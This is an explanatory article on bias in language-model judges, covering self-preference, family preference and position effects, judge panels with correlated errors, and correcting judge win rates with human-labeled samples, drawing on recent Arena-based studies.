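| Correction from human-labeled samples | Errors that occur at the same rate in the labeled sample | Errors that differ between candidates, wide intervals |

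### What leaderboards do now

Artificial Analysis draws each judge at random from a panel of three, so a candidate from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is judged by a model from its own developer about a third of the time. If each judge gave its own family 5 extra percentage points, as in the earlier example that matched the averages of Awuni and colleagues, these candidates would gain about 1.7 percentage points over candidates from other developers, or roughly 12 Elo points in close matchups. The gains would cancel in matchups between candidates from two of these three developers.

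In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges each candidate's responses against its own. Self-preference reduces every outside candidate's log-odds of winning by the same amount, which lowers their win rates but barely changes their ranking. Candidates from OpenAI may still gain from family preference. Arena describes Arena-Hard as having 500 fixed items, a language model as the judge and no human labels, so its data alone can't show whether the judge agrees with people.

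Arena's main rankings use human votes. Arena shows the best models more often, whichever company made them. This would distort raw win rates but not Bradley–Terry scores, which account for the strength of a model's opponents. In July 2026, Arena added AutoEval scores, calibrated ratings for models that don't yet have enough votes (Arena, 2026). If language models supply these ratings, calibrating them to votes on older models would put them on the right scale but would not remove a judge's preference for a particular new model. That month, Arena also launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as human preference, which adds some evidence of quality beyond voters' preferences.

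### One judge, in one order or both

Random order, swap-and-average, and counting reversals as ties all give a response the same expected score, so they shrink quality gaps equally, and none of them removes source effects. Balancing the orders exactly is still better than drawing them at random because it reduces variance. For the earlier judge that picked A 90% of the time when A came first and 40% when it came second, exact balancing reduces the variance of A's win rate by 27% for the same number of independent verdicts.

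For some judges, order hardly matters on average. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges from four providers and found position biases of at most 0.04, compared with style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose. But a judge can react to order in individual comparisons without favoring either slot overall. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the judges in the next study, gave the same verdict each time researchers repeated a comparison in the same order, but its verdicts for the two orders disagreed in 14% of comparisons. The disagreements therefore came from the order, not from random variation between runs.

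### Five judges on 4,000 human-voted battles

Without human labels, an evaluator can check one judge's conclusion only against another judge's. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how useful this check is. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles in which a user had preferred one of two responses, covering nine systems and 33 pairs of systems. Five judges from three providers compared the responses in both orders, and if a judge's preference reversed with the order, it counted as a tie.

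The table compares each judge's Bradley–Terry ranking with the ranking from human votes. The last column covers the 23 pairs with a statistically significant winner in the human votes. It shows how many of these pairs also had a significant winner in the judge's verdicts, and how often the two winners matched.

| Judge | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | Pairs ranked differently, out of 36 | Same verdict in both orders | Conclusions matching human votes |
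|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 4 | – | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim predicted that judges would agree poorly with individual votes but still rank the systems much as people do, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The median correlation was 0.67, so the prediction failed. Agreement with individual votes was low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a strict measure here because the sample contained no human ties, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. The published figures imply that, when the judges' ties are excluded, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter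 about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%.

The human ranking is uncertain because ten of the 33 pairs had no significant winner, so even a perfect judge might not reach a correlation of 1 with it. Low agreement with voters doesn't mean poor judgment. The two larger Claude models agreed less with voters than the cheaper Haiku did, perhaps because they gave more weight to correctness, but the study didn't test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its results.

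More verdicts would not have made the weaker judges reliable. On 22 of the 23 pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to find the same winner as the full set of human votes at least 95% of the time. Reaching this standard took 50 or more human votes on eight pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reach it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively, with up to 100 verdicts each.

### What agreement between providers showed

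Han and Kim then counted only the conclusions that two of the three cheaper judges shared. On average, 90% of these matched the human votes, compared with 80% for the same judges alone. The 10-point difference (95% interval 5 to 19) supported their prediction that replication helps.

The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, so checking one against the other changed nothing. An evaluator who already had Haiku would have done worse by checking it against Luna, because the check discarded 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept the wrong one. Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell whether a check is removing mistakes, changing nothing, or discarding correct conclusions.

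The three cheaper judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where none of them declared a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This may reflect a bias the judges share. But each battle had only one vote, and if that voter made an unusual choice, all three judges would disagree with it for good reason.

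The study departed from its registered plan in two ways, both disclosed. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they didn't open the hosting account it required. They also changed the majority vote so that judges with ties or missing verdicts abstain. They made both decisions after seeing the results for the three Claude judges. The change to the majority vote doesn't affect any of the hypotheses. The prediction about rankings would have failed even with the sixth judge, because the median correlation would have been 0.78 if that judge had scored perfectly. Including the sixth judge could have changed the result on replication, which rests on three judges.

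### Which providers the judges favored

This table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less support each judge gave each provider's systems than human voters did. The last column is the judge's figure for its own provider minus its average for the other four.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own minus others (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 (14.1 to 21.1) |
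| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 (9.8 to 16.3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 (−16.7 to −10.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 (−8.2 to 0.3) |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 (16.1 to 22.4) |

Flash-Lite appears to have the strongest preference for its own provider, and Haiku appears biased against its own. Differences in judge sensitivity could explain much of both results. Voters ranked Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four, followed by Alibaba's, Mistral's and then Anthropic's three. Both judges' departures from the votes follow the same order, from positive for the top systems to negative for the bottom ones. A fair judge that is less noisy than a single voter would produce this pattern, because its win rates would be further from 50%. Flash-Lite's support for Google's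 systems is also only 2.9 points higher than that of Haiku, which comes from another provider.

Sensitivity can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favor Anthropic's systems, which voters ranked last. But it is unclear whether this is a preference for their own provider. Opus supports those systems 21.1 points more than Flash-Lite does and 14.4 points less than Luna does. These two outside judges disagree too much for the column-wise contrast to give a stable answer. Han and Kim likewise conclude that the preferences are systematic but that provider identity alone doesn't explain them.

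### Twelve judges on Arena

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Han and Kim, Arena, 30 September 2026) compares twelve models' verdicts on 1,460 English text battles from that year with the users' votes. Its headline result is that the judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. It also reports that most of the judges favored responses from sibling models.

The size of the bias depends on how often voters chose the judge's own responses. If voters picked them in 40% of battles, a judge that picked them 70% more often would do so in 68%, a shift of 1.2 in log-odds. If voters picked them in 50%, the judge would pick them in 85%, a shift of 1.7. Part of the difference may also come from a preference that all the judges share, since they agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. Comparing each judge with the other eleven on the same battles would remove that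 part.

When the judges were unanimous, their choice matched the user's vote in only 60.6% of battles, so a unanimous panel is not a safe substitute for human votes. The judges weren't necessarily wrong in the other 39.4%, because people also disagree with one another. Collecting several votes per battle would show how much of the gap comes from disagreement among voters.

### Excluding judges from the candidate's family

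An evaluator can avoid self-preference and family preference by ignoring each judge's verdicts on its own family. This ranks candidates almost as well as the full equation does. When the equation gives each judge its own family coefficient, most of the information in a judge's verdicts on its own family goes into estimating that coefficient, and the other judges' verdicts determine the family's estimated quality. An evaluator who ignores the own-family verdicts can't measure the bias, but may not need to.

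Exclusion works less well if the remaining judges have leanings of their own. In Han and Kim's study, it would leave Luna and Flash-Lite to judge comparisons between Anthropic's systems and those from Mistral or Alibaba. Across all their comparisons, these two judges support Anthropic's systems by an average of 6.8 points more than human voters do, while the average for all five judges is 4.1 points. If the two judges lean the same way in the comparisons with Mistral and Alibaba, exclusion would move the result further from the human votes.

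Models from different developers can also be related. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favor student models related to them, for example through training data. An evaluator who excludes judges only by company name could still let a judge score a candidate that another company trained on that judge's outputs.

When judges grade responses separately, excluding them from grading their own family's candidates can create a new bias. Suppose one of four judges gives grades 0.4 points lower than the others. Candidates from that judge's family aren't graded by it, so their average is 0.1 points higher than that of equally good candidates graded by all four. Fitting a severity term for each judge removes this bias.

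### Nine judges worth two votes

Adding judges dilutes any one judge's self-preference but does little about errors the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these shared errors in nine models from seven families, using four tests of 1,000 items each. Three were language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer. The fourth, RewardBench, required choosing the better of two responses.

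The earlier formula for correlated verdicts on one prompt also gives the number of independent votes a panel is equivalent to. On MNLI, one of the inference tasks, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would equal only 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of panel | Accuracy of best judge | Predicted for independent judges |
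|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing a panel with its best judge is unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires the correct answers, as Kohli acknowledges. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average. An evaluator without labels still gains from a panel, though much less than one would expect from the number of judges.

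Choosing judges from different families hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more similar and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

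People often split on these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd. But the correlation remained high on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes there. When the whole panel agreed on an MNLI item, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

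Inference labels have no author, so most of this evidence concerns shared mistakes rather than source effects. A panel of judges from several model families still helps against self-preference, because each judge is biased toward a different candidate.

### Changing who is on the panel

Awuni and colleagues measured how many pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel, with one judge from each of the four families, with other panels. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

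These appear to be winners on individual prompts, since the interval is about as wide as expected for a count over all 1,164 prompt-pair combinations. Changes in opposite directions can cancel when an evaluator averages over prompts, so the ranking of the families may change much less. Family preference is also not the only cause, because replacing one judge with an unrelated one would change some outcomes too.

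Position effects explain the most extreme case. A panel with only the Gemma judge differed from the reference on 58.3% of outcomes. That judge reversed most of its verdicts when the order changed, and each reversal became a tie. The Qwen judge, which reversed the fewest, differed on 22.1%. An evaluator who reports only how often outcomes change can therefore mistake an unstable judge for a biased one.

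### Adjusting judges toward their consensus

Some researchers recalibrate each judge's scores using the panel's consensus instead of human labels. This works if the judges' biases cancel. In the worked example, with position effects removed, the log-odds that judges a, b and c preferred candidate A were 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4. Their average is 0.4, which is A's true advantage, so moving each judge's log-odds toward the average removes the family preferences of a and b.

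If the panel has a second judge from family a with the same preference, the average rises to 0.525. The adjustment then treats part of that family's bias as quality and overcorrects judge b. Balancing the families prevents this, but it doesn't correct a bias that most judges share. All five of Han and Kim's judges supported Mistral's and Alibaba's systems less than voters did, by an average of 12 points for each company. Adjusting toward the judges' consensus would move Haiku, the judge closest to the voters on both companies, further from the voters.

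### Correcting win rates with human labels

Human labels can reveal errors that the whole panel shares. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a small labeled sample to estimate two rates. Let q₁ be the share of a candidate's true wins that the judge recognizes, and q₀ the share of its true losses. If the judge reports a win rate of p, the corrected win rate is

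(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose people prefer a candidate in half its comparisons, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of those wins (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of the losses (q₀ = 0.7). The judge counts the other 30% of losses as wins, so it reports a win rate of 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

The correction assumes that the two rates are the same in the labeled sample as in the full evaluation. Self-preference violates this assumption if the evaluator estimates the rates from other candidates. Suppose both rates are 0.8 for other models, but 0.9 and 0.7 when the candidate is the judge's own model. Using 0.8 for both turns the reported 60% into 67%, which is further from the true 50%. Using the same rates for every candidate also leaves their ranking unchanged, because it rescales every score in the same way.

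Estimating the rates separately for each candidate solves both problems but requires labels for every candidate. Lee and colleagues did this for six models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human-labeled comparisons as the calibration sample. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

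An evaluator who has labels could also estimate the win rate from them alone. For a candidate that wins about half its comparisons, the corrected estimate is more precise than the labels-only estimate only if the judge agrees with the labels at least 85% of the time, assuming q₁ and q₀ are equal and the judge has compared an unlimited number of responses. At 90% agreement, a corrected estimate using 100 labels is as precise as a labels-only estimate using about 180. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on the labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

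### When simpler practice is enough

A biased judge can still produce the correct ranking if each quality gap, measured in the judge's log-odds, is larger than the source effect. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry scores of neighboring families differ by 0.11 to 0.14. A family preference of 5 percentage points is about 0.20 in log-odds for close pairs, so a single judge from the weaker family would tend to reverse two neighbors. A preference of that size would not reverse Qwen and Yi, the strongest and weakest families, whose scores differ by 0.37.

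This helps explain why AlpacaEval closely matched Arena's ranking across 38 models of widely varying quality, while most of Han and Kim's judges did poorly on nine popular systems. Simple win rates are therefore adequate for deciding whether a model belongs near the top or the bottom of a long list, but not for choosing between the top two.

Fuller models also need more judges and stronger assumptions. An evaluator with one judge, or judges from only two families, can't identify a source term. That evaluator should fit a position term, leave out the source term and say that the scores may include self-preference. Having too few judges is a weaker reason to leave out the source term when the evaluator could easily add more. Han and Kim collected 60,000 verdicts for about $157.

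Excluding own-family judges is a good default for a leaderboard that still has at least two unrelated judges for each pair. The evaluator should check that those judges give similar results, and repeat the check when the candidates change. Measuring self-preference, however, requires the excluded verdicts.

One good judge can work as well as a panel. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs, slightly better than the majority vote of all five judges. But an evaluator needs human votes to find such a judge. About 200 votes would be enough to tell a judge like Flash-Lite from one like Luna, while telling Haiku from Sonnet could take several hundred. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison for new kinds of tasks, since a judge that matches Arena's voters on everyday questions may not match experts on medical ones.
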